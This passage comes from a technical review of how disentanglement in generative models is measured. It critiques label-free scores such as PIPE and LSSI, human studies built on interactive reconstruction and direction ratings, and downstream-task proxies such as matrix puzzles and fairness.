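| ControlVAE | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.0016 |

The models' order by PIPE is the reverse of their order by MIG. Their PIPE scores improve as their reconstruction error rises. Four averages are too few to establish a pattern, and three of the MIG values are close together. Still, this is what one would expect if losing information about the factors makes the test easier to pass. UDR has a similar bias towards models that find few factors.

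Variation predictability, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also trains a network on a model's own images. It generates pairs of images that differ in one latent dimension and measures how well the network can predict which dimension changed. Unlike PIPE, it doesn't need an encoder, so it also works for GANs. Estermann and Wattenhofer suspect that it favours models with few active dimensions, because the network has fewer possible answers.

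### The Latent Space Separation Index

Images are an awkward case for a score based on individual input features, since a pixel has little meaning by itself. In a table of wine measurements, each column has a name, so it is useful to know which columns a latent dimension affects. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, start from a table A with one row per latent dimension and one column per input feature. They propose two ways to fill it:

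- The traversal method moves one latent dimension through a range of values while holding the others fixed, and records the variance of each output feature. For small movements, each entry is proportional to the square of the corresponding entry in the decoder's Jacobian.
- The regression method predicts each latent dimension from the input features. It splits the weights into a part that the dimensions share and a part specific to each dimension, and keeps only the specific part.

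The Latent Space Separation Index, or LSSI, measures how little the rows overlap:

LSSI = c₁ · c₂ · Σ ‖|A_k| − |A_j|‖₁ / Σ (‖A_k‖₁ + ‖A_j‖₁)

Both sums run over all pairs of rows k and j, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a row. The fraction is 1 when no feature has a non-zero entry in more than one row, and 0 when all the rows are identical.

The factors c₁ and c₂ lower the score in two cases where a high fraction would be misleading. Both use the p largest entries in the table, where p is the number of features. c₁ is the share of features that have at least one of these entries. c₂ measures how evenly these entries are spread over the latent dimensions. If π_k is row k's share of the total of these entries, the effective number of dimensions is K_eff = 1/Σπ_k², and c₂ = (K_eff − 1)/(K_max − 1), capped at 1, where K_max is the largest number of informative dimensions found in any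 run.

For example, suppose two latent dimensions have the rows (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 3, 3). The differences add up to 12 and the entries to 16, so the fraction is 0.75. The four largest entries are 4, 4, 3 and 3, which cover all four features, so c₁ is 1. The rows' shares of these entries are 8/14 and 6/14, which give K_eff = 1.96 and c₂ = 0.96. The LSSI is therefore 0.72.

In their experiments, Lang and colleagues trained five or ten models, matched the models' latent dimensions, and averaged their tables before computing the index. The formula also works on one model's table, but their results don't show how reliable the index would be in that case.

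### Tests of the index

Lang and colleagues compared LSSI with labelled metrics on two artificial datasets. FA15 has 15 features generated from 4 factors, and FA100 has 100 features generated from 6. They trained six kinds of VAE on each, including their own method, bfVAE. These are the results on FA15:

| Method | LSSI, traversal | LSSI, regression | beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
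| bfVAE | 0.891 | 0.979 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.987 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.962 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| VAE | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.841 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| beta-VAE | 0.366 | 0.906 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The table only partly supports the reported consistent relationship between higher LSSI and higher labelled scores. The beta-VAE has the lowest traversal LSSI but the third-highest FactorVAE score. Traversal LSSI has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the beta-VAE score and 0.64 with the FactorVAE score. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.66 about one time in eleven. On FA100, four of the six methods have perfect scores on both labelled metrics, so the only agreement that can be checked is that LSSI also ranks the beta-VAE, the one clear failure, last.

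The two ways of filling the table can also give very different scores. The beta-VAE on FA15 scores 0.366 with the traversal method and 0.906 with the regression method. Discarding the shared weights probably explains part of the gap, because it removes some of the overlap that the index is supposed to measure.

Lang and colleagues caution that LSSI is a "non-causal proxy" for disentanglement. It describes how separate the latent dimensions look in terms of the input features. Showing that the dimensions match the real causes of variation generally requires known factors, interventions on the data, or assumptions about the subject.

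On real data, the highest traversal LSSI was 0.184 for handwritten digits, 0.116 for CelebA and 0.081 for gene activity in tumours. Lang and colleagues attribute the low value for genes to the fact that one gene can take part in several biological processes. If so, even a perfectly disentangled model would have overlapping rows, so a low LSSI may reflect the data rather than a fault in the model.

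### What a 45-degree rotation does to each score

The rotated model from the discussion of training losses is a useful test for all these scores. Its latent dimensions u and v each mix the factors a and b.

| Score | Effect of the rotation |
|---|---|
| Correlation between dimensions | None if the factors have equal variance |
| Perceptual path length | None |
| Variation predictability | Little or none |
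| PIPE | None for normally distributed factors, but lower for evenly distributed ones |
| Topological score | Can change if the factors produce different shapes |
| LSSI | Can fall or rise |

Perceptual path length can't detect the rotation because every path through the original latent space has an equally long counterpart in the rotated one, with the same images along it. Variation predictability has a similar problem. Changing u raises or lowers size and position together, while changing v raises one and lowers the other. A network can learn to tell these two changes apart as easily as a change in size from a change in position.

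For normally distributed factors, u and v are independent, so shuffling them has no effect and PIPE misses the rotation. If a and b are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pairs (u, v) fill a diamond, and shuffling puts about one pair in six outside it. For instance, u = v = 1.41 corresponds to a = 0 and b = 2, but b never exceeds 1 in the data. An ideal discriminator would be right 63% of the time, which gives a score of 0.74, compared with 1 for the original model. If u and v are drawn evenly from their observed ranges instead of shuffled, half the pairs fall outside the diamond and the score is 0.5. But the theorem's construction produces an entangled version of these factors whose dimensions are independent and evenly distributed, and that version scores 1 under both procedures.

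The topological score can detect the rotation on the tube. In the original model, fixing one dimension leaves a circle and fixing the other leaves a line. After the rotation, fixing either u or v leaves a piece of a spiral, so both leave the same shape. But if the factors are size and horizontal position, fixing either one leaves a line both before and after the rotation, so the holes don't differ and the score can't detect the rotation.

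LSSI changes under the rotation, but not always in the right direction. Suppose a affects only the first two of four features and b only the last two, so that the rows of the traversal table are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) and the LSSI is 1. After the rotation, both rows become (1, 1, 1, 1) and the LSSI correctly falls to 0.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values a + b and a − b, where a sets the overall brightness and b sets the contrast. A disentangled model has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and its LSSI is 0. The rotated, entangled model has one latent dimension for each pixel, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its LSSI is 1. The index gives the entangled model a perfect score and the disentangled model the lowest possible score because it rewards dimensions that affect separate features, whether or not those features correspond to separate factors.

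## Studies with people: rating traversals and using the controls

People looking at a latent traversal can spot, without labels, a mixed dimension that the single-model scores miss. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that researchers originally judged disentanglement by eye, and many papers still print traversals beside their metrics. But a few rows of images are a weak test, and few researchers have measured how well people can understand or use a model's latent dimensions.

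### What a row of images can hide

Usually the researchers who built a model draw the traversals, choose which rows to print, and describe what each dimension does. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024), a typical example, compares models trained on images of handwritten digits with and without its proposed constraint. It reports that without the constraint, changing the rotation of a 5 sometimes produces a 0 or a 6. Readers can check this in the images, but the researchers who judged them knew which came from their own method.

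Researchers also tend to print their best examples. *GANSpace* (2020), which finds meaningful directions in the latent spaces of trained GANs, describes one of its figures as "a selection of interpretable edits". Such a figure shows that good directions exist but not how common they are. If only 5% of a GAN's 512 latent dimensions happened to look meaningful, that would be about 26 dimensions, enough to fill a page.

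The starting image matters too, because a traversal varies one dimension from a single starting point. Suppose a dimension moves small sprites to the right and large sprites downwards. A row that starts from a small sprite shows only the horizontal movement, so the fault is visible only if there is also a row that starts from a large sprite. A row that covers a short range of values can also hide side effects that appear outside that range.

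*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), the paper that introduced FactorVAE, concluded that traversals can show when a model has failed but can't reliably compare algorithms. A fair comparison would need traversals from several starting images, many seeds and several points in training. Human judgement is also slow and subjective. With ten latent dimensions, five starting images and the 1,800 models that Duan and colleagues evaluated per dataset, someone would have to look at 90,000 rows, which would take 125 hours at five seconds each.

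Inspection works best for finding specific faults. *Disentangling by Factorising* shows a model that captured position and size but ignored rotation, yet got a perfect beta-VAE score. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found the same pattern in its own models, which had almost perfect beta-VAE scores although generally only two of the five dSprites factors looked well learned. Viewers can easily check both claims because they only have to see whether anything rotates.

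Ranking models by eye is harder. *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (2019) compared six methods using five metrics that need labels. The beta-TCVAE scored marginally best, but the traversals suggested that no model was truly disentangled and that DIP-VAE-II, which had scored poorly, was promising. The study concluded that the metrics were inadequate. That may be right, but "promising" is a much vaguer judgement than "doesn't rotate", and the case for UDR over DCI rested on similarly vague judgements.

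### Two tasks that people can pass or fail

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, replaced opinions about traversals with tasks that have right answers. To test the tasks themselves, they needed models whose order they could assume in advance, so for each of two artificial datasets they used three models with five latent dimensions:

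- The true generator uses the ground-truth factors themselves as its latent dimensions.
- A VAE separates the factors partly.
- An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs without a VAE's noise or KL term, mixes them heavily.

One dataset was dSprites. The other, Sinelines, consists of curves with 64 points, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ · sin(z₄t + z₅)

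The five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

In the single-dimension task, a person sees one output and guesses whether a particular latent dimension has a low, medium or high value. "Low" means the 1st to 5th percentile of that dimension's values, "medium" the 48th to 52nd, and "high" the 95th to 99th. To help, the screen shows either traversals (five rows of seven outputs) or exemplars (eight example outputs for each of the three levels). The person answers two questions per dimension and sees the correct answer after each.

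Interactive reconstruction makes people use all the dimensions together:

1. Draw two latent vectors, z and z′, and decode them into a starting output and a target.
2. Show both outputs, the percentage by which they agree, and one slider for each latent dimension, set to the values in z.
3. Let the person move the sliders, updating the output immediately, until the agreement reaches a threshold. This was 90% for the artificial datasets.
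4. Allow the person to skip the question after 30 seconds of active trying.

Because the model generated the target, some slider setting always reproduces it exactly. Ross and colleagues expected people to find that setting more reliably and efficiently when they understood what the sliders did. They recorded the share of questions people completed, the time taken, how far people moved the sliders, the error accumulated along the way, and a difficulty rating from 1 to 7.

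Ninety people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part in the main experiment. Fifteen people did each combination of dataset and task, counting the traversal and exemplar versions of the guessing task as separate tasks. Everyone used all three models in random order. Three students also tried the tasks while describing their thinking aloud.

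### Results with a known generator

The table shows the average results alongside two metrics that use ground-truth labels. The last column gives the share of correct answers in the exemplar version of the single-dimension task, where guessing would give 0.33.

| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Reconstructions completed | Difficulty (1–7) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, true generator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
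| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.76 |
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.61 |
| Sinelines, true generator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.81 |

On both datasets, completion rate ranks the three models in the same order as DCI and MIG, but correct guesses rank them in a different order.

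Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 would be significant by chance if there were no real differences. They therefore divided 0.05 by 435 and required a p-value below 0.00011. Completion rate was the only measure on which the true generator beat the autoencoder at this level on both datasets. The VAE's differences from the other two models had p-values between 0.0009 and 0.006, which did not meet this threshold. The correction is strict because many of the tests overlap, but the study firmly establishes only that the task separates the best model from the worst.

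People left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved even with the true generator, so a completion rate should be compared with the rate for a perfect representation rather than with 1. The rate also depends on how patient people are, since they could give up after 30 seconds.

The comments from students who thought aloud fit the numbers. One student named all five dSprites sliders of the true generator almost immediately, but couldn't tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. On the dSprites VAE, the same student noticed that two sliders moved the sprite diagonally, because horizontal and vertical position had been rotated by 45 degrees. This was confusing and led to more trial and error. On Sinelines, where the VAE had one slider for slope and another for intercept, people found the VAE about as easy as the true generator. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, so the difficulty ratings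 may reflect a difference that DCI misses, though the datasets also differ in difficulty.

### Why the entangled autoencoder won at guessing

In the exemplar version of the single-dimension task on Sinelines, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true generator. The difference had a p-value of 0.003, which doesn't meet the corrected threshold, so chance may have contributed. Ross and colleagues also found specific reasons in the displays for the difference.

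The autoencoder's examples of low values were often very similar to each other, as were its examples of high values. If all eight "high" examples are nearly the same curve, a person can match the curve in the question to that group without knowing what the dimension controls. The students described doing this, and one called it "blind trust" in visual matching.

The true generator had the opposite problem, because some of its factors are hard to see in a still picture:

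- A low phase lies between 0.06 and 0.31 radians, and a high phase between 5.97 and 6.22. A full turn is 6.28, so the two ranges sit on either side of the same point, and the waves differ by only 7 to 36 degrees.
- When the amplitude is near zero, the curve is almost a straight line, and changing its frequency has no visible effect.
- When the frequency is low, the wave is so stretched out that a change in amplitude can look like a change in slope.

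Rotation in dSprites is even harder to judge. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, so for these two shapes the low, medium and high examples all appear within 18 degrees of the same orientation. Accuracy on rotation and phase was close to the 33% expected from guessing, while accuracy on shape, size and slope approached 100%.

Displays can also cause errors. With traversals, people struggled with questions about a sprite's horizontal position, which varied in the same direction as the row of images, but answered questions about its vertical position almost perfectly. With exemplars, accuracy on both kinds of question fell between those two levels.

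Asking people whether they understood didn't distinguish the models either. After the single-dimension questions on Sinelines with exemplars, average agreement with the statement "The dial makes sense" was 3.73 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the true generator. People can be as comfortable with a dimension that has no meaning as with one that has a clear meaning, if the task doesn't require them to use the meaning.

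### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used interactive reconstruction on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose only ground-truth factor is the digit itself. Label-free methods are meant for datasets like this. They recruited 15 people per model, each of whom used only that model, and lowered the agreement threshold to 75%. One of the models was a beta-TCVAE trained with the digit labels, which had a separate control for choosing the digit.

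| Model | Latent dimensions | Completed | Difficulty (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| beta-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| beta-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| beta-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 20.7 |

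The models ranked in the order researchers in the field had expected. Ross and colleagues believe theirs was the first evidence that methods which improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models easier to understand on real data. However, the clearest gap is between the autoencoder and the model trained with labels. Among models trained without labels, the beta-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder is suggestive at best, with a p-value of roughly 0.01 estimated from the reported averages and spreads.

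The researchers' exclusion rule probably made the hard models look better. They kept only people who had solved at least one of the seven questions, partly because some never noticed the control for choosing the digit. This kept 88% of the people who used the ten-dimensional model with digit labels, but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The autoencoder's 0.35 is therefore an average over only the minority who solved at least one question with it.

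Ten students also used three of the models while thinking aloud, and could type a label beside each slider. All ten found the model with digit labels easier to understand than the autoencoder, and eight found the ordinary beta-TCVAE easier than the autoencoder. At five dimensions, students gave several of the sliders in the model with digit labels matching names, such as "Rotation" and "rotate", or "width" and "Wide". Most of the autoencoder's sliders got one label or none. Independent labels that agree are better evidence than a rating, because people are unlikely to agree by chance on what a meaningless slider does.

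### What success at the task means

A person can solve a reconstruction question without understanding the model, by moving one slider at a time until the agreement percentage stops rising. The students did this when an autoencoder's sliders made no sense to them, and one found it so easy that they could have held a conversation while doing it. Ross and colleagues argue that understanding still explains most of the differences in performance. People who understood the sliders could often set them in one pass. Performance also improved over successive questions most consistently for the true generators and the model with digit labels.

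Another explanation is that some models have a smaller range of possible outputs. If a model can draw only a narrow range of digits, its targets are easier to match, because each target is one of its own outputs. A decoder that produced the same image for every latent vector would get a perfect score, and it would pass the PIPE test in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, the completion rate rises with reconstruction error among the four models in the table that had no digit labels and have a reported error, from 0.35 at an error of 7.2 to 0.62 at 25.4.

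Ross and colleagues reply that the model with digit labels reconstructs better than the ordinary beta-TCVAE and still does better on the task, and that the true generator for Sinelines has no reconstruction error. These are good counterexamples, but both models had access to true factor values. For models trained without labels, the main evidence against this explanation is what the ten students said.

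The distance measure also affects the result. On dSprites, it is the total difference between the two images divided by their total brightness. If a sprite of 100 pixels covers 80 pixels of an equal-sized target, the images differ in 40 pixels out of 200, and the agreement is 80%. But if the sprites don't overlap, the agreement is 0% whether they are nearly touching or in opposite corners, so the percentage can't guide people until the sprites overlap. On MNIST, eight of the ten students said the percentage didn't match how similar the digits looked to them.

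The study also compared only three models each on dSprites and Sinelines and seven on MNIST. That is enough to show that the task can separate very good models from very bad ones, but not that it could rank 50 seeds at one setting. Running the task on the 5,400 models in the UDR study would cost about $300,000 before fees, at 15 people per model and the MNIST rate of $3.75 per person.

### More sliders

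Ross and colleagues expected that using every dimension at once would overwhelm people when a model has tens or hundreds of them. Their results show early signs of this. When the model with digit labels went from five dimensions to ten, the completion rate hardly changed, but the students' agreement that they understood many of the dimensions fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5.

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, measured the effect of adding sliders. They gave 138 people online the same kind of reconstruction task, using faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, and between one and ten sliders. Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by an estimated 19% and the time by about 22 seconds. It also lowered the odds of a higher rating for slider interpretability by 34%. Dang and colleagues recommend showing people at most three to five sliders at once.

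Part of this effect may come from the sliders themselves. Dang and colleagues assigned them, in order, to the directions of greatest variation in the GAN's latent space, so each added slider also controlled a direction with less variation, which may have been harder to interpret. But everyone worked through the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, so practice should have made the later ones easier.

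The study also tested whether speed and accuracy reveal how people work. Half of each person's tasks used sliders with small preview images along them. The previews reduced the number of adjustments by an estimated 17%, and people chose which slider to move next instead of working down the list. Neither completion time nor final accuracy changed significantly, so someone who recorded only those measures would have missed the difference in strategy, and could miss a similar difference between two models. Dang and colleagues conclude that the previews taught people how to operate the model but did not necessarily help them explain it. They also did not show the agreement percentage, because people in the earlier study had sometimes watched it instead of the sliders.

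In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of this comparison. Fifteen students rebuilt six images of wild animals with each of two interfaces to StyleGAN2. One had sliders for directions that apply across the whole latent space, and the other let people pick a small region and explore the directions of variation within it. The students were about equally accurate with both, but they took longer and needed more interactions with the regional interface.

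Li and colleagues measured accuracy as a distance between latent vectors, but noticed several cases in which the image with the larger distance looked closer to the target. They judged this by eye, and their own method had produced the images that looked closer, but the problem is real because equal distances in a latent space need not look equally large. Participants found both interfaces slightly opaque. Some said the sliders became harder to interpret from top to bottom, as one would expect if the lower-ranked directions are less meaningful.

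### Ratings of directions in GANs

Rating takes less effort than reconstruction because a person only has to look. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) learn a set of directions for a trained GAN. Alongside the directions, they train a second network that is given an image before and after a shift along one of them and predicts which direction caused the change. This training favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

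They then asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to rate the directions. For each direction, an assessor saw ten random images changing along it, and answered two questions:

- Does the direction have the same effect on all the images?
- Does it change a single factor that is easy to interpret?

A direction counted as interpretable for an assessor only if that assessor answered yes to both questions. The score for a set of directions is the average of these judgments over all assessors and directions. The table compares this score with the second network's accuracy, which can be measured without people or labels.

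| Measure | Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Human rating | Single latent dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Human rating | Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Network accuracy | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Network accuracy | Single latent dimensions | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
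| Network accuracy | Learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The learned directions have the highest rating on every dataset, but on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution faces, the margin over random directions is only 0.01. The paper also shows striking edits to faces from this GAN, but such examples can be unrepresentative, since 70% of the judgements went against the learned directions.

The network's accuracy is a poor substitute for human ratings. It is highest for the learned directions on every dataset, but the learning procedure directly optimises it. Between random directions and single dimensions, accuracy and human ratings favour different sets on three datasets. On the fourth, the assessors rejected both sets completely, although the network was right at least 85% of the time. The number of directions also distorts accuracy. On the ImageNet GAN, learning 15 directions gave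 an accuracy of 0.99 and a human rating of 0.30, while learning 120 gave an accuracy of 0.85 and a rating of 0.69. Estermann and Wattenhofer suspected the same bias in variation predictability.

Voynov and Babenko tried another automatic score, called Direction Variation Naturalness. They shift generated images both ways along a direction and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They use this classifier to label real images, train a second classifier on those labeled images, and test it on the generated ones. The second classifier should do well if the direction corresponds to something that varies in real images. On ImageNet, however, random and learned directions both scored 0.71, although people had rated the random ones 0.19 and the learned ones 0.69.

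People rate each direction separately, so a set can score well even if many of its directions do the same thing. Among the random ImageNet directions that assessors called interpretable, 84% changed the geometry of the image, always by zooming. People would probably also accept a direction that moves an object diagonally as a single, easily named change, although it mixes two of the usual factors, horizontal and vertical position. The same limits apply when people or automated methods rate SAE features one at a time.

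Researchers can ask people to judge side effects directly when comparing methods. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) had 20 people rank four methods on seven edits to faces, such as making a person bald. Each person saw five faces and was told to prefer methods that made the change convincingly while keeping everything else fixed, especially the person's identity. These instructions are close to the definition of disentanglement. But the researchers had already chosen and named a direction for each edit, so the ranking doesn't show how many of a method's directions would make sense to someone seeing them for the first time.

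Other studies ask people about their own experience. In *GANravel* (2023), participants used a tool to separate mixed GAN directions by hand, then rated their success on a seven-point scale. *LatentVerse* (2026) asks people who have used its software on their own representations whether it helped them interpret and compare those representations. Such answers are useful for improving a tool, but the identical 3.73 ratings for a true generator and an entangled autoencoder are a reason not to treat them as measurements of disentanglement.

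## Performance on later tasks as a proxy

Researchers can also test how useful a model's latent dimensions are to a learning algorithm, rather than to people as in the reconstruction studies. They freeze a trained encoder, feed its latent vectors to a second model, and measure how well or how quickly that model learns a downstream task, such as sorting sprites by colour. The task needs labels only for the quantity of interest, which are usually easier to obtain than labels for every factor.

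This proxy is based on the common argument that disentanglement helps with later tasks. If one latent dimension stores colour and nothing else, a model that needs colour can read that dimension and ignore the others. The model should therefore need fewer examples and be less affected by changes in position or size. Using a later task to test for disentanglement requires both that disentangled representations do better on it and that a representation that does better is probably disentangled.

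Even if disentangled models usually do well on a later task, a model that does well isn't necessarily disentangled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are disentangled, and 80 of those do well. If 30% of the 900 entangled models also do well, that adds 270, so only 23% of the successful models are disentangled. If only 5% of the entangled models do well, the share rises to 64%. The value of the test therefore depends on how often entangled models succeed, but most experiments test only whether disentangled models do well.

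### Matrix puzzles

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) was the largest early test of that claim. It used puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images with the bottom-right image missing, and the solver picks the missing image from six candidates. One to three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the first row might contain three hearts and the second three squares, while colour and position vary. The solver has to notice that shape is constant within each row and choose the candidate that keeps it constant in the third. The five wrong candidates are altered versions of the right one that break the rule.

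The images came from 3D Shapes and a modified dSprites that varied the colours of the sprite and background instead of rotation. On each dataset, the researchers trained six kinds of VAE with six settings per kind and five seeds per setting, which gave 360 representations in total. They then trained ten reasoning networks with different hyperparameters on each representation, 3,600 in all. A reasoning network takes the latent vectors of the eight visible images and one candidate, processes every pair of vectors, and scores the candidate.

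Networks that received the true factor values did well after a few training steps, while those that had to learn their own image encoder from scratch did poorly on average, and some never did better than chance. So the puzzles are much easier when the factors are already available in a convenient form.

The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each label-based metric and the average accuracy of the reasoning networks at several points in training. During the first 20,000 steps, the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated highly with accuracy on both datasets. The DCI score correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. The stronger predictors mainly measure whether each latent dimension captures only one factor, while MIG and SAP mainly measure whether each factor is captured by only one dimension. A label-free score that agrees closely with MIG may therefore be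 a poor predictor of performance on this kind of task.

The advantage faded with more training. After 100,000 steps, no labelled metric correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error correlated much better. Van Steenkiste and colleagues expected this, because a flexible network with enough examples can learn to undo the mixing of factors but can't recover information the encoder discarded. When they split the models into a better and a worse half by final accuracy, the FactorVAE score still strongly predicted early performance in both halves. Lower reconstruction error helped only in the worse half.

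Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so the "few examples" for which disentanglement helped were as many as 640,000, out of 3.2 million in the full run. Anyone who uses such a task as a proxy has to choose how long to train, and a long run would mostly measure how much information each encoder keeps.

A high score on a labelled metric might also reflect how easily a model can predict the factor values from the representation, whether or not they occupy separate dimensions. This confound is weaker for the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, which depend only on identifying which factor stayed fixed, not its value. Since these two scores were the best predictors of puzzle performance, the confound probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The correlations pool different methods and settings, so they show little about whether the puzzles could identify the best of several seeds at one setting.

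### Why an earlier study found no saving in examples

The 2018 study of more than 12,000 VAEs had reached a less favourable result. Its downstream task was to predict each factor's value from the latent vector, using either logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. On dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on 3D Shapes, models with higher labelled scores also predicted the factors more accurately. On other datasets the relationship was weak or absent. The researchers then tested whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed, and found no reliable effect.

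Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, and the results are compatible because the experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Factor prediction (2018) | Matrix puzzles (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict each factor's value | Find which factors stay constant and apply the rule |
| Learner | Logistic regression or boosted trees | A network that compares pairs of images |
| Training data | 100 and 10,000 labelled images | 32,000 to 3.2 million puzzles |
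| Measure | Accuracy with 100 images divided by accuracy with 10,000 | Accuracy at a given point in training |
| Datasets | Seven | Two |

The choice of measure probably matters most. Suppose a classifier trained on one representation has an accuracy of 0.60 with 100 images and 0.80 with 10,000, and a classifier trained on another has 0.45 and 0.60. The first is better at both sizes, but the ratio of small-sample to large-sample accuracy is 0.75 for both. The ratio can even favour a representation that contains no information about a factor, because the classifier then guesses at both sizes and the ratio is 1. Accuracy alone, however, rises whenever the representation contains more information, disentangled or not.

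The tasks also require different computations. A classifier predicting a sprite's size has to read size from one vector, while a network solving a puzzle has to check whether each of several factors is equal across images, which is simple if each factor has its own dimension. Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe the earlier prediction task as much simpler than theirs and their own result as complementary to it.

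The 2018 researchers also warned against reading too much into their negative result, because few of their models were well disentangled. Together, the studies support a narrow version of the first claim, in which disentanglement speeds up learning on some relational tasks with simple images, but they don't support the broader claim that it generally reduces the number of examples needed.

### Label-free scores and task performance

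A label-free score that predicts how useful a representation will be has practical value even if it agrees only moderately with labelled metrics. Duan and colleagues tested UDR, which rates models by how well they agree across seeds, on two downstream tasks.

The first task measures the fairness of a classifier. A classifier predicts one factor from the latent vector, and another factor plays the part of a sensitive attribute, such as a person's age in a real application. The classifier is unfair if its predictions change with the sensitive factor:

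unfairness = 1/|S| · Σ TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

The sum runs over the |S| values s of the sensitive factor. The TV (total variation) distance compares the classifier's overall distribution of predictions ŷ with its distribution when the sensitive factor equals s. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the difference in the probability of "yes". If a classifier labels half of all sprites "large" but 80% of those on the right, the right side contributes 0.3.

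Duan and colleagues trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled images and averaged the unfairness over all choices of target and sensitive factor. They used 60 models for each of three classes of VAE on each of two datasets. UDR had an average rank correlation of 0.8 with fairness. Earlier work reported an average of 0.72 for metrics that use labels, but on a different set of models. The difference of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence that UDR is the better predictor.

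The second task used COBRA, a reinforcement-learning agent that plans how to move coloured sprites into groups. COBRA uses a network to divide each scene into objects and encode each one. The researchers trained this network with ten seeds for each of three values of β, then counted how many steps the agent needed to reach a 90% success rate. UDR scores had a correlation of 0.56 with data efficiency. The models with the highest UDR scores needed about 66% fewer steps than those with the lowest.

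Holtz and colleagues repeated both kinds of test with their score based on training histories. The table drops the signs, so a higher number always means a stronger link between better scores and fairer predictions or faster learning. The first row comes from the UDR experiments, the second is the average reported in earlier work, and the others come from the training-history experiments.

| Score | Fairness | Agent's data efficiency |
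|---|---|---|
| UDR | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Labelled metrics, average from earlier work | 0.72 | – |
| Training-history score | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| beta-VAE score | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MIG | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The label-free scores predict these two tasks about as well as the labelled metrics do. The training-history score has the highest correlation with data efficiency, but it leads the FactorVAE score by only 0.03, which means little without many models. With the 30 models in the UDR experiment, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between about 0.25 and 0.77. The training-history score also gives one value per setting, and the agent test used only four values of β, so its correlation of 0.59 is probably based on few independent data points.

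UDR's 0.56 may reflect differences between the three values of β more than differences between seeds. The task also depends mainly on colour and position, so a representation that kept those two separate and mixed everything else could do well on it.

Fairness has a different weakness as an indicator of disentanglement, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly fair. If a model has lost all information about shape, a classifier predicting shape will give nearly the same answer whatever the sprite's size or position. UDR tends to favour models that find few factors, and such models may get good fairness scores for this reason. This could account for part of the 0.8 correlation, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

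It is also risky to infer that two scores agree because both correlate with performance on the same task. Suppose that, in one set of models, UDR had a correlation of 0.8 with fairness and a labelled metric had 0.72. The correlation between UDR and the labelled metric could still be as low as 0.16, because the two scores could predict different parts of the variation in fairness. A score that predicts task performance well is useful to someone who cares about the task, but it is much weaker evidence about disentanglement.

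### Selecting models with pairs of images

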